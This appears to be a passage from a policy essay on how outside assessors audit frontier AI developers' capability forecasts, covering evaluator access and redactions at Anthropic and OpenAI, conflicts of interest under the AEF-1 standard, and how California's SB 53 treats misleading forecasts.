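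METR's main analysis found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. When METR repeated the fit with other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. A reader who saw only the first interval would have been too confident that progress had sped up.

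Other people can't repeat much of this work. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could tell readers where the redactions mattered, but readers still have to trust its judgment.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can reach their own conclusions. Readers could then also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, doubt that transparency alone can work, because companies have good reasons to keep many details secret. They want auditors with deep access who choose their own metrics instead of checking the ones the company selected. Several of the paper's authors work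 for organizations that would do the auditing, so they have an interest in the proposal.

For its forecasts, a developer could publish scores and dates, which reveal little about how it trains its models, and let auditors see the rest. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when its assumptions fail. Under that rule, an approved forecast would expire as soon as a new model scored well above the predicted trend.

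### What outside assessors may see and publish

The terms for outside assessors have improved, though not evenly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

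OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, but the arrangements the company announced in November are narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four outside groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). These limits would make a specification search hard to detect, because the discarded forecasts would probably appear in conversations and not in the final document. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

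One of the four groups, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

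Transluce, another of the four, has a restriction that would matter more for a forecast. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The full findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of its foundation's board and oversees the company. In the running example, a developer that releases its models three months after finishing them has a 27-hour model on sale and a 48-hour model that it hasn't released. An assessor under these terms could publish the 27-hour figure but not the 48-hour figure, which is the only one that shows that work on the safeguards is already late.

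### How independent the assessors are

Ties between an assessor and a developer matter because the developer may lose a great deal if the assessor says that a crossing is near. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes AEF-1, the standard that many evaluators use. Its checklist covers whether an evaluator currently works for the company or a direct competitor, but not a job that ended last month or an offer for next month. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

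In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, an evaluator in METR's October assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. In another, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still held, but it doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

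The criticism of the checklist seems right. But Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR wasn't hiding them. None of the examples shows that a tie changed a finding. In the same week, METR contradicted Anthropic on whether its July models might already have crossed the threshold.

A strict ban on ties to developers would also be hard to apply, because few people can do this work and many of them have worked for a developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. Random assignment and central payment, both used in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, would go further. They would work even with four or five qualified groups, as long as the developer couldn't refuse the group it was assigned.

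### False statements and investors

SB 53 prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A published forecast of when a model will cross a capability threshold could fall under either category. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, which covers forecasts from most of the methods in this field.

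The law would probably apply to a developer that published a forecast it didn't believe. If its own analysts put the crossing 9.5 months away and it told the public 21.5 months because that let it wait, it would have trouble showing good faith. It would have a much better defense if it had sincerely convinced itself that the 80% success rate was the right one to use. The prohibition therefore deters deliberate choice, which is probably the rarest of the three ways a motive can affect a forecast, but does little to deter motivated reasoning. Selection falls somewhere in between, since a manager who collects three forecasts and publishes the one with the latest date may believe it.

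Anthropic's August report is a borderline case. In it, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. A court would probably not call that false, because it matched the best estimate in the private version, an estimate Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. Leaving out the uncertainty may not be enough to make the statement misleading either, although, according to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

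A regulator could require developers to submit every projection of AI progress they give investors and to explain any difference from their safety forecasts. Comparing the two could provide better evidence of what a company believes. The comparison would work best for the growth rate, since a company would struggle to defend two different doubling times for the same measure.

The company could respond by giving investors revenue forecasts and leaving out time horizons. It may do that anyway while it prepares to list its shares, because the US legal protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover initial public offerings. The regulator's next best option would be to compare the safety forecast with executives' public remarks. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that an avalanche of fundamental advances in training could come "as soon as 2027". If OpenAI's safety forecast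 assumed a plateau that year, the regulator could ask why it differed so much from his remarks.
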